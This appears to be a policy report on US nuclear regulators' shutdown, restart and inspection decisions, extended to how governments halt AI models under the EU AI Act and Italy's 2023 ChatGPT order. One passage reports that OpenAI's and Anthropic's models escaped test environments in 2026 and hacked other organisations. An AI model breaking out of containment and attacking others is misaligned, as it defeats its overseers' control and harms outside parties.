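GAO reviewed the process the following month and considered the NRC's actions reasonable, but criticised the lack of criteria for what the agency and the company should do before a restart. It recommended four minimum requirements: NRC approval of the company's corrective action plan, inspections to check that the company had carried it out, an independent review of the NRC's own actions, and public participation. The NRC adopted guidelines containing all four in March 1990.

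The restart panel also dates from this period. One of the NRC's regional offices tried it at Pilgrim and Peach Bottom, and a regional official said in August 1989 that the panels had been effective but took a lot of staff time, according to the NRC's minutes.

The NRC accepted criteria for restarting a plant less than three years after GAO had unsuccessfully urged it to write guidelines for shutting one down. Restart criteria are easier to write because the agency already knows what went wrong at a particular plant and can list what the company has to fix. The company also wants the list, because it cannot earn money from the reactor until it has satisfied the NRC. Shutdown criteria have to cover failures that nobody has seen yet, and they can force the agency to act when it would prefer to wait.

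### Davis-Besse: an order that the NRC did not issue

Events at Davis-Besse have twice shown the risk of waiting. In 1979 the NRC recommended that the plant's owner install a third auxiliary feedwater pump so that the steam generators would have enough water in an emergency. The NRC let the company study alternatives, and the company did not agree to install the pump until 1984. In June 1985, with the pump still not installed, the plant lost both its main and auxiliary feedwater. The NRC later admitted to Congress that it had waited too long.

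At a hearing in May 1986, members of Congress asked all five NRC commissioners what would count as an undue risk to the public. GAO's account shows little agreement among their answers, although they were applying the same law and some of them were discussing the same event. James Asselstine said that the NRC should have shut Davis-Besse down before the equipment failed. Lando Zech knew of nothing at any plant in 1985 that had amounted to undue risk. Nunzio Palladino, then the chairman, saw no undue risk because plants had the equipment, trained staff and procedures to cope with a wide range of incidents.

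The second case, at Davis-Besse, began in 2001, after workers at another plant found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the nozzle could break off and let cooling water drain from the reactor. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's licensee, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage at the end of March 2002.

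In November NRC staff drafted an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year, but the agency did not issue it. FirstEnergy offered to bring the outage forward, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February. During the inspection that followed, workers found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, which was much worse than the cracks. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the high-pressure water inside.

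The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The agency's leadership rejected this and defended the decision as a reasonable safety judgement given the information available. GAO reported in 2004 that the NRC's risk analysis had been flawed. It recommended, as it had in 1987, that the agency write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, and the NRC again disagreed.

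The NRC staff who drafted the Davis-Besse order were worried about cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole, so the decision was better than some accounts make it look. The order would have stopped the reactor 47 days earlier than the compromise did, and the hole had been growing for years. But the NRC knew it could not rule out dangerous cracking without an inspection, and it set a date for that inspection and then negotiated the date with the company. FirstEnergy could say what an early outage would cost, while the staff could offer only an uncertain estimate of risk, and that imbalance favours delay whatever the motives of the people involved.

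A firm rule that tied operation to the inspection would have helped. If the December date had been a condition of the licence, FirstEnergy would have had to shut the plant or persuade the NRC to grant an exception. Because the date was only a request, the NRC needed a legal order to enforce it. A trigger based on colours would not have helped, because the NRC did not grade the corrosion Red until 2003, when the plant had been shut for more than a year.

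Once the NRC knew about the hole, it was much stricter. It required the plant to get NRC approval before restarting, set up an IMC 0350 panel and kept the plant shut until March 2004. The following year, on the advice of its Davis-Besse task force, it changed the IMC 0350 chapter so that a significant operational event could bring a plant into the process.

### Fort Calhoun: a restart under IMC 0350

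Fort Calhoun was a single-reactor plant on the Missouri River, owned by the Omaha Public Power District. The utility shut it for refuelling in April 2011. That June the river flooded and surrounded the site, and a fire broke out in electrical switchgear. By autumn the plant was in Column 4, and in December the NRC moved it to the IMC 0350 process. The agency authorised the restart two years later, on 17 December 2013.

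The NRC never had to order the reactor to stop, because Fort Calhoun was already shut down. A confirmatory action letter was enough to keep it shut while the company investigated. The NRC did not settle on a Red finding for the fire until April 2012. By then its managers had been using the stricter process for four months, which they could do without waiting for the finding.

#### The panel

The head of the regional office chooses the panel's chair and members, and headquarters agrees to the choice of vice chair. The chair is usually a senior regional manager. Other members typically include branch chiefs, the plant's project manager at headquarters and its senior resident inspector. The NRC still uses the charter of Fort Calhoun's panel as its model. Under that charter, the panel could act only with its chair or vice chair and three other members, at least one from headquarters.

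The panel reviews the plant's last four quarters of operation, plans the inspections, and assesses the equipment and the safety culture. It relies heavily on people who already know the plant. That saves time, but some of them may have missed or tolerated the problems that led to the shutdown. The full Column 4 inspection reduces this risk by using mostly outsiders. The panel's main safeguards are its headquarters members and the requirement that headquarters agree to the restart.

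#### The checklist

The panel writes a restart checklist, which the head of the regional office approves. It is supposed to discuss the contents with the licensee and reach agreement on them, but it also looks for problems independently. An issue can go on the list for any of these reasons:

- The NRC grades it White or higher, even if it has nothing to do with the original shutdown.
- It led to a cited violation, meaning one for which the NRC issues a formal notice.
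- It means the licensee cannot maintain and operate the plant within its design and licensing basis.
- It leaves the NRC without assurance that the licensee can or will avoid undue risk to the public.
- It shows that managers failed to deal with earlier significant concerns.
- The licensee needs a licensing decision from the NRC before restart, or has to act under the terms of a letter or order.

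Several of these resemble the examples for Column 5 but are much easier to meet. The NRC looks for multiple escalated violations before it stops a running plant, whereas one cited violation is enough for the restart checklist. The difference is greatest for White findings. No number of Whites can move a running plant past Column 2, but a single White can go on the checklist of a plant that is shut down. The restart criteria in the 2023 version of IMC 0350, which was still on the NRC's list of current manual chapters in late August 2026, do not exempt Whites that the licensee found itself. The panel can leave a White off the checklist, but it should record why.

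Some of this difference makes sense. A company can repair equipment more easily while the reactor is shut, and a plant with known management problems deserves more suspicion. But the danger from a faulty pump does not depend on whether the reactor was running when someone found the fault. If one White problem is serious enough to delay a restart, six at a running plant should arguably lead the NRC to at least look more closely.

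#### Authorising the restart

When the licensee believes that it is ready, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The licensee assesses its own readiness, and NRC teams inspect the plant.
2. The panel confirms that the licensee has dealt with the checklist and met the restart conditions in any letter or order.
3. The panel holds a public meeting near the site, as close to the planned restart as possible.
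4. The panel sends the head of the regional office and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation a written recommendation, with its reasons.
5. The head of the regional office authorises the restart, if that director and a deputy executive director agree. For a plant under an order, the Executive Director or the Commission may also have to approve.

The panel should also ask NRC staff whether they have concerns about the restart, and consider having inspectors watch the startup around the clock. The licensee does not have to finish every improvement before the restart. The panel can defer long-term work, but it has to record its reasons if it lets the plant restart with selected issues unresolved.

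#### After the restart

The panel normally stays in charge for one or two quarters after the reactor restarts. A long shutdown leaves some performance indicators without enough data. The trip rate, for instance, is not meaningful for a reactor that has not run for a year. Inspectors therefore have to do more until the indicators have enough data again.

Before returning the plant to normal oversight, the NRC looks for safe operation, improving performance, a working corrective action program and controls on the problems that caused the shutdown. The plant then rejoins the Action Matrix on much the same terms as a plant leaving Column 4.

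The process takes a lot of the NRC's resources too. The agency expects each case to affect all four of its regions, and tells managers to make sure inspections elsewhere do not suffer. Its staff also watch the licensee's other plants, in case the company pays for the recovery by cutting maintenance there.

Fort Calhoun returned to normal oversight in 2015, and its owner closed it for economic reasons in October 2016. As at Pilgrim, this left little time to see whether the improvements would last. The NRC revised IMC 0350 in 2018 to reflect what the Fort Calhoun panel had learned.

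### How far to rely on judgement for the final step

Peach Bottom is the best argument for leaving the final step to judgement. The NRC stopped the reactor within about eight days of learning something alarming about the people running it, long before anyone could have quantified the risk. Under a rule that required a set of Yellow or Red findings first, the plant would have kept running for months.

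The NRC's research director made a broader version of this argument to GAO in 1987. He said the agency could not write a "cookbook" for shutdowns because it had to consider each plant's licence, design, staff and management. GAO accepted that the final decision had to depend on the individual case, but it still wanted the NRC to tell companies roughly where the threshold lay so they would know when they were getting close.

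GAO's argument was stronger than the NRC's. The need for judgement in unusual cases does not explain why the NRC could not commit itself in more ordinary ones. At Davis-Besse, for example, the agency had already decided which inspection it wanted and when. It could have said that a plant at high risk of cracking must shut down if nobody had inspected it by that date, without first defining unacceptable performance in general.

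The cases also suggest that whether a reactor is already running or shut matters more than the wording of the test. NRC staff have to justify stopping a running reactor to a company with a strong financial case for delay, whereas the company has to show that a shut reactor is ready to restart. The same agency that negotiated over 47 days at Davis-Besse kept the plant closed for two years once it had found the hole. That change was partly due to what the NRC had learned, and a shut reactor is also generally less dangerous, so the agency could be patient. But Fort Calhoun followed a similar course, and there the NRC did not have to argue for stopping the reactor.

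Three cases cannot show how often the NRC gets these decisions right. They are well known because something went badly wrong, and the agency may have rightly allowed many plants to keep running. Pilgrim in 2017 was probably one of them. The public rarely learns enough about such decisions to judge them, because the NRC does not have to publish its reasons each time it decides to leave a plant in Column 4.

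A modest improvement would be to set thresholds that require a decision but leave its outcome open. Managers already have to consider every quarter whether to move a Column 4 plant to Column 5. The NRC could require a senior official to sign and publish the reasons for letting such a plant continue, and do the same when any licensee misses a date for an important safety inspection. For the most serious overdue inspections, it could require the plant to stop unless that official approves an extension. The official could still make the wrong decision, but would have to take responsibility for letting the plant run, and the company could no longer gain time because the NRC had not decided.

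## Checking whether the process catches decline in time

The Action Matrix protects the public only if a declining plant moves up the columns before the decline becomes dangerous. US reactors run better than they did in 2000, and nearly all are now in Column 1. There is much less evidence that the NRC spots decline early. Its own reviewers concluded in 2023 that it was good at noticing warning signs at plants in the lower columns but less effective at getting licensees to act on them. In March 2026 the Commission approved a 38 per cent cut in routine inspection hours.

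### Where plants have been since 2000

*Reactor Performance* (2024), published by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, contains David Lochbaum's calculation of each reactor's average column from the last quarter of 2000 to the last quarter of 2023. The average for all 106 reactors was 1.22. Each quarter outside Column 1 counts as at least 2 in the average, so the reactors must have spent at least 78 per cent of the time in Column 1.

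LaSalle Unit 1 in Illinois averaged 1.00, so it never left Column 1. Fort Calhoun had the worst average, 2.28. Davis-Besse averaged 1.76 and Pilgrim 1.69. These averages are only a rough guide to severity, because one year in Column 4 raises a reactor's average as much as three years in Column 2. They also don't show when a reactor was in trouble. It is unclear from the table how quarters under the IMC 0350 process were counted, which matters for Fort Calhoun and Davis-Besse.

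Recent results are better than the long-run average. For 2024, NRC (2025) put 85 of 94 reactors in Column 1 and nine in Column 2. For 2025, NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 in Column 1 and five in Column 2. The average column was therefore 1.10 for 2024 and 1.05 for 2025. No reactor was in a higher column in either year, whereas three had been in Column 4 in early 2017. According to Gavrilas, only two plants had entered Column 3 since 2016.

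But the columns are a poor measure of the trend, because the NRC raised the thresholds for entering them in 2015 and again in 2026. An empty Column 3 is now weaker evidence of good performance than it was before those changes. The findings and events are a better measure of the trend.

### What the trend figures measure

King used several trends to argue that plants had improved enough to need fewer inspections.

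| Measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Findings above Green, per year | 2015–2024 with 2000–2014 | Down about 70% |
| Performance indicators above Green, per year | 2015–2024 with 2000–2014 | Down 86% |
| Reactor trips, per year | Since 2020 with 2000–2004 | Down about half |
| Accident precursors, per year | Trend over 25 years | Down about 60% |

The NRC counts an event or a degraded condition as an accident precursor if it carried, or added, at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. Thirteen reactors closed during the period and four started or restarted, but King found essentially the same trends per operating reactor. Trips rose slightly towards the end of the period.

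Gavrilas also examined how the more serious problems had come to light. Of the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, 65 per cent came from a group of sources that included:

- self-revealed problems, which showed themselves by affecting equipment or operations
- reactive inspections, which the NRC carries out after an event
- inspectors' follow-up of the event reports that licensees must submit
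- resident inspectors' samples, in which they pick a few problems each year and check how the licensee handled them.

The other 35 per cent came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

The 65 per cent combines four sources, and Gavrilas did not give separate figures for them. Three of the four normally start with something going wrong, but resident inspectors may have caught some problems before anything failed, so the share that the NRC noticed only after a failure could be lower. The breakdown also leaves no room for the large engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws, so they apparently produced few or none of the 84. That could mean the engineering inspections were poor value, or that licensees checked their designs carefully because they knew a team was coming.

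### Better plants or a less sensitive measure?

Reactor trips are the best evidence that plants improved, because whether a reactor tripped hardly depends on inspectors' judgement. King also reported that self-revealed Green findings fell by 25 to 50 per cent over 20 years, depending on the years compared. Those findings depend less on an inspector's interpretation than findings identified by NRC staff.

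The more dramatic 86 per cent fall in indicators above Green could have come from a much smaller improvement in performance. Suppose reactors average one unplanned trip a year, and trips happen independently. About 1.9 per cent of reactors will then have four or more in a year, which is roughly what it took to turn the trip indicator White. If the average halves, only about 0.2 per cent will, so a 50 per cent improvement cuts the number of White indicators by about 90 per cent.

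King gave two reasons for the fall in findings above Green that have little to do with how well licensees perform. Part of the fall came from the NRC's re-evaluation of some of its security thresholds, and much of the rest came from plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous.

Suppose a badly maintained pump once added 3 in a million per year to a plant's core damage frequency, which rates as White. The licensee then installs a backup that works nine times out of ten. The same bad maintenance now adds 0.3 in a million per year, which rates as Green. The plant is safer, but its maintenance is no better, and the colour has become less useful for spotting an organisation in decline.

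Green findings are the least reliable evidence. Their number held fairly steady from 2006 to 2014, fell by almost 75 per cent from 2015 to 2020, and then rose again. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) attributed the fall largely to a change in how the NRC screened findings. King blamed the pandemic's effect on inspections for the low point in 2020, and gave Green findings less weight than the other trends.

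Both explanations are partly right. Judging by trips and precursors, about half as much goes wrong now as in 2000, which is a large improvement. The steeper falls in colours overstate how much licensees have improved. None of these national totals can show whether the NRC would notice one plant getting worse.

### Whether small failings predict bigger ones

Events at the Davis-Besse plant cast doubt on the designers' assumption that cross-cutting weaknesses would eventually show up in the cornerstones. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency's reviews of whether employees could raise concerns had missed existing problems there. In 2004 the Commission told staff to account for safety culture more fully in the process, and from 2006 inspectors labelled findings with more detailed causes, known as cross-cutting aspects.

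McKenna's review tested whether those labels gave useful warning. A team of NRC staff used data from 2007 to 2021 on plants in Column 1. They counted each plant's labelled findings in a year, along with signs such as allegations from workers, and checked whether the plant moved to a higher column or had an accident precursor or a reactive inspection the following year.

| Findings in one year | Share that left Column 1 the next year |
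|---|---|
| 14 or more labelled human performance | 42.4% |
| Fewer than 14 | 17.5% |
| 6 or more labelled as failures to find and fix problems | 43.2% |
| Fewer than 6 | 17.0% |

Plants with many labelled findings were about two and a half times as likely to leave Column 1 as the others. The team put a tenth of plants in this high group. As a rough estimate for 100 plants, about 4 of the 10 in the high group would decline, as would about 16 of the other 90. The warning would therefore identify a group at real risk, but more than half of its alarms would be false and it would miss about four-fifths of the declines.

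The outcome was also mild, since a single White could move a plant out of Column 1. The study shows that many small failings tend to precede a somewhat larger one, but it was not designed to test whether they precede a dangerous decline.

Safety culture also may not explain the whole pattern. About 80 per cent of Green findings carried a label, so a plant with many labels was usually a plant with many findings. Some NRC regions recorded far more findings than others. Green findings and findings above Green were both more common before 2015, so plants in those years were more likely both to be in the high group and to leave Column 1. The review describes no adjustment for region or year. Comparing plants within the same region and year would be a much better test.

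A 2014 NRC review had found no correlation between cross-cutting issues and a plant's column. But a cross-cutting issue was a formal conclusion that NRC managers reached only if they also doubted the licensee's ability to fix the problem, whereas the 2023 team used the underlying counts. Both results may be right, and if so, the NRC had useful data but was turning it into a poor warning.

#### What happened at individual plants

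Five plants had reached Column 4 or the IMC 0350 process since 2006: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. The team concluded that safety culture weaknesses had contributed to the decline at all five, and that the NRC's failure to get early action was a factor in every case the team reviewed. At Browns Ferry, the NRC had used every option the programme gave it for long-standing cross-cutting issues, without lasting effect. At Pilgrim, it had identified two themes but decided that neither amounted to a formal issue.

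Reviewers who already know that a plant failed will find warning signs more easily, and the team did not look as hard for them at plants that stayed out of trouble. But the Browns Ferry case is hard to dismiss as hindsight, because the NRC recorded its concerns at the time.

Grand Gulf in Mississippi is the most useful case for judging the current rules. McKenna does not name the plant but cites a Grand Gulf inspection report. Inspectors documented safety culture concerns there as early as 2016. The plant had three Whites in the same cornerstone within four years, and then a Yellow that put it in Column 3 in 2020. Under the rules before December 2015, two Whites would have put it in Column 3 sooner and allowed the NRC to assess its safety culture. The team thought this might have prevented some of the later problems.

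Duane Arnold in Iowa and Point Beach in Wisconsin, however, are evidence for the higher threshold. Both entered Column 3 in 2013 under the old rules, with results that would have put them only in Column 2 under the later ones. Neither showed significant safety culture weaknesses, and neither had gone beyond Column 2 again by the time of the review. A lower threshold would have brought earlier help to Grand Gulf, but also broader inspections at plants that did not need them.

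The team called the NRC's safety culture oversight "highly effective" in Column 4 and partially effective in Columns 1 and 2. It based the Column 4 rating partly on the fact that none of the five plants had returned to Column 3 or 4. That is weak evidence, because there were so few plants and Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim closed soon after they recovered. The rating for Columns 1 and 2 matters more for catching decline, since nearly every plant is in those columns.

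#### What the NRC did with the results

The team recommended letting the NRC independently assess safety culture at some Column 2 plants. Felts (2023) rejected this in *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations*, arguing that the Commission had deliberately raised the threshold for stronger action in 2015 and that the Column 2 inspection already checked whether the licensee had considered safety culture. He also rejected a regular safety culture inspection of 60 to 80 hours at every plant, which the Commission had turned down in 2004.

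Felts did agree to improve training, and to prompt NRC managers to raise safety culture concerns with licensees after quarterly reviews. He also agreed to expand an existing inspection to cover the rest of safety culture, since it covered only whether workers felt free to raise concerns. He aimed to finish the changes by the end of 2023. In June 2025, Gavrilas was still citing the 2021 version of that inspection procedure.

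Meanwhile the NRC had made its formal warning much harder to trigger. Gavrilas counted 18 occasions since 2015 when a licensee had enough similar findings for a theme. Under the earlier threshold there would have been 89. Half of those would have lasted only one assessment period, so many might have been noise. But some inspectors told the staff that the new threshold was too high for the programme to be effective.

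### Audits and self-assessments

In a September 2013 report, GAO pointed out the differences between regions and urged the NRC to analyse them. Those differences make raw counts of findings a poor way to compare plants, because the same plant could have looked better or worse depending on which regional office inspected it. It could also have been more or less likely to reach a theme, since themes depend on the number of findings.

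GAO (2026) reported that the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations GAO identified in May 2025. One area GAO highlighted was how the NRC uses risk information in its decisions. The other areas, which include the licensing of advanced reactors, have little to do with catching decline at existing plants.

The NRC inspector general's 2002 report on Davis-Besse and 2019 audit were narrower. Neither measured how often the process misses a declining plant.

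The NRC also assesses itself every year. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) reported that 12 of 17 measures were Green, two Yellow and three Red. The measure for completing baseline inspections was Red, which Aird attributed to the government shutdown in late 2025. Seven resident inspectors' offices had also fallen below 90 per cent staffing. These measures track whether the NRC did its planned work, not whether that work caught problems in time.

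The Commission had allowed staff to suspend some self-assessment activities for 2024 and 2025, including the annual report to the Commission, because the ADVANCE Act required a similar review. That review led to the inspection cuts.

### The March 2026 decision

King's plan reduced the baseline programme at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. In 2000 the programme had taken about 2,165 hours.

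| Inspection area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Corrective action, indicator checks and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

The percentages here are calculated from the hours, and two differ slightly from King's own. Part of the reduction had been in place since July 2025, when inspectors began examining the minimum number of items each procedure allowed instead of aiming for an average number.

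At least two resident inspectors will remain at every site. They will take over some of the regional specialists' work and act as a reserve for extra inspections. The NRC will also merge several procedures and do some reviews remotely. Flood protection, for example, no longer has its own procedure, and inspectors will cover it when they check equipment or preparations for bad weather. King also proposed fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

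The Commission's memorandum of 25 March 2026 approved the plan with changes. One change kept the team inspection of corrective action programs in a smaller form. King had wanted to end the inspection because it had produced none of the 12 White findings that inspectors made under the corrective action procedure in ten years.

The commissioners cut engineering inspections by more than King had proposed. He wanted to replace the existing inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with an annual inspection of 175 hours. The Commission approved the 175-hour inspection but only once every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 per cent in the inspections best suited to finding design flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. After the vote, the NRC still gave the overall reduction as 38 per cent. If King's other figures still hold, the true reduction is probably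 somewhat larger, even after adding back the corrective action inspection.

The security cuts needed a separate vote, on 3 April. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* said the new approach would use about half the resources and assess a plant's security as a whole, rather than work through a list of requirements as inspectors had before. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected that the NRC was phasing out NRC-run mock attacks, which Congress had required after September 2001.

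### The case for and against the cuts

The NRC argues that it was spending too much time on several areas of oversight. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* said these areas took significant resources but produced "very few findings or safety benefits". According to Nilsen's March 2026 CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has…*, senior NRC official Jeremy Groom made the same point to staff about security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness.

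Groom was right that the numbers are small. Inspections in those three areas produced about 29 findings above Green in ten years, or roughly three a year nationwide. But they accounted for 35 per cent of all findings above Green while using 27 per cent of baseline hours. They produced more of these findings per hour than the rest of the programme, yet the NRC cut those inspections by almost half. The findings may have been less dangerous than a failed safety pump, or may have rested on security thresholds that the agency has since changed. Either would be a reasonable defence of the cuts, but a different one from saying that the inspections found little.

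An NRC spokesman, Scott Burnell, told Nilsen that annual inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours since 2018 while safety and security had steadily improved. That record cannot show how plants will perform under 1,245 hours, because the process has never run at that level. Licensees may have improved for commercial reasons, since every reactor trip costs them money, or partly because inspectors kept checking.

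The critics in Nilsen's report made two arguments. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists mainly feared that the White House had undermined the agency's independence. Macfarlane pointed to Fukushima, where Japanese regulators had let the operator largely inspect itself. An anonymous NRC staff member made the more practical argument that inspectors had found significant problems that licensees had missed. The staff member did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but did expect the NRC to overlook more problems.

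The practical argument is the better guide to what the cuts themselves might do, and King largely conceded it. The drawbacks he listed included missing some hidden faults, less consistency between regions, and a delay in spotting early signs of declining performance. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, told CNN that a reduction was not wrong in itself but that the NRC had to check whether it had done the right thing.

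It is also uncertain whether the agency could reverse course. The Commission said it could adjust the programme again after a "significant decline in safety performance". But in the same memorandum, it told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus shifted away from oversight. Crowell told senators in May that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The Commission can restore inspection hours with a vote, but replacing experienced inspectors would take much longer.

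### What would reveal a hidden decline

King set December 2028 as the target for a review of the new programme. The Commission also ordered a wider assessment of how this and other regulatory changes work together, and a review of the engineering inspections 24 months after they begin. That review replaces one due in 2027, which would have evaluated the previous set of changes. If the NRC spreads the new inspections evenly over three years, about a third of sites will not have had one when the review starts.

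A fall in findings won't by itself show that plants have improved, because inspectors will spend fewer hours looking and the new "more than minor" screen will discard many of the problems they do find. Counts of plants in each column have the same weakness, now that multiple Whites no longer combine to move a plant into a higher column.

Reactor trips and other events are more informative than inspection findings because they happen whether or not an inspector is there. If events rise while findings fall, the NRC is probably missing problems. Precursors are useful too, but the NRC should count events separately from hidden faults. It counts every White finding in reactor safety as a precursor, so less inspection could lower the precursor count without making any plant safer.

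Two years of data will reveal only a large change in the number of precursors. If there are normally ten a year, the NRC would expect about 20 in two years, and chance alone would often move that total by four or five. The NRC could easily mistake a rise to 25 for bad luck, but not a rise to 40.

The time a fault exists before anyone finds it would be a more sensitive measure, and risk analysts already estimate it. If that time grows from months to years, the NRC and licensees are catching problems later, even if the number of findings is falling. The NRC could also track how many problems above Green were revealed by a failure, provided it separates those from the resident inspectors' samples that Gavrilas grouped with them.

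The most convincing test would be to inspect some randomly chosen sites at the old depth. Inspectors could screen everything they found under both the old and new rules. If they found serious faults that the shorter inspections had missed, the NRC would have direct evidence that the cuts were letting problems go undetected. Inspecting a dozen sites at the old level would take about 9,000 extra hours a year, roughly a fifth of the hours the cuts save if the country has about 55 sites.

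Before it sees the results, the NRC should also decide what would make it restore the hours. The Commission did not say how large a decline would be "significant", so staff could explain away a moderate rise in trips or in the age of faults in 2028 as easily as act on it.

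## How decisions to halt AI systems are made today

No government has written an Action Matrix for AI, but regulators have cut off users' access to AI models at least twice, and the leading developers have described conditions under which they would hold back a model themselves. These halts can be compared with an NRC shutdown order on five points: what evidence triggers the halt, who decides, how fast it takes effect, how the company can challenge it, and what ends it.

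The table covers one power that the EU has not yet used against a model and two halts that governments have imposed.

| | NRC shutdown order | EU AI Act, Article 93 | US export-control letter, June 2026 | Italian privacy order, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | A halt must be "necessary and appropriate" | No published standard | Apparent breaches of data protection law |
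| Who decides | Senior NRC managers | The European Commission | The Commerce Secretary | The national privacy regulator |
| Speed | Immediate if safety requires it | No set timetable | Immediate | Immediate |
| Challenge | A hearing | A right to be heard, then the EU courts | Limited access to the courts | A reply to the regulator, or the Italian courts |
| What ends it | The licensee meets the restart conditions | No criteria in the article | A second letter, with no criteria published beforehand | The company meets published conditions |

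The three powers to halt AI systems mainly control who may use a model. A company under any of these halts could generally keep developing the model and running it internally. Only the companies' own frameworks and one bill in Congress directly address stopping development.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026, but it has to wait until August 2027 to use them on models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

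Four articles set out what the Commission can do:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from one of the most capable models.
3. Under Article 93, it can request that the company comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
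4. Under Article 101, it can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists measures in an order that suggests escalation, but the Commission does not have to follow that order. The Act sets a specific level of evidence for only one of these measures. The Commission can request risk mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The next clause, on restriction, withdrawal and recall, is subject only to the general test that a request be necessary and appropriate.

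Read literally, the Act lets the Commission have a whole model withdrawn on less specific evidence than it needs to ask for a new safeguard. The drafters probably did not intend this. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a court might well expect it to evaluate a model before seeking its withdrawal. But a company cannot tell from the Act which test results would cause it to lose access to the European market.

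The article's first clause lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. Another gap is that it leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. If the Commission wants a company to reduce a safety risk, it apparently has to carry out an evaluation first, unless the company volunteers to do so.

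The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a company before it requests a measure. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter, which gives companies a reason to make such offers. The result resembles the NRC's confirmatory action letter, except that the company's promises become legally enforceable.

The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so it relies on fines if a company ignores a request. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A developer that expected to earn far more by keeping its model on sale might be tempted to pay, although openly defying the Commission would have other drawbacks.

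The EU has written much more detailed procedures for fining a company than for stopping its model. An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 applies only to evaluations and to proceedings that may end in a fine (Article 1, EUR-Lex). It covers how companies must give access to their models, how they can respond to preliminary findings and when they can see the case file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

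For a withdrawal, the company has to rely on general rights that the Act borrows from EU product law, as the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. These rights normally give the company at least ten working days to put its case, but in an emergency the Commission can act before hearing from it. The company can then go to the EU courts, though filing a case does not suspend the measure.

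### The Commission's first test

The Commission may soon use some of these powers in response to incidents in summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

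OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so more than four months will have passed before any formal investigation begins. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August, which explains some of the delay. Even so, the NRC took only a week to order Peach Bottom shut after a tip about sleeping operators. Opening an investigation is also an earlier step than ordering a shutdown, because it would not restrict either company's models.

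It is also unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins, which happened during tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the Act might apply if the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

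If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the Commission has little power over a model when its developer knows least about it. Even if they are wrong, withdrawal is a poor remedy for a laboratory accident, because a company cannot withdraw a model it has not released.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A regulator ordered the first well-known halt under a privacy law. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for collecting the data used to train ChatGPT, did not check users' ages and gave too little information to the people whose data it collected. A recent leak of user data added to the Garante's concerns. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the day after the order.

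The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure. EU data protection law lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data, so the Garante did not have to show that ChatGPT was dangerous in any wider sense. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response and could have challenged the order in court.

On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and ask users in Italy for their age. Most of these changes were due by 30 April, but OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce a fuller system for checking ages. It restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

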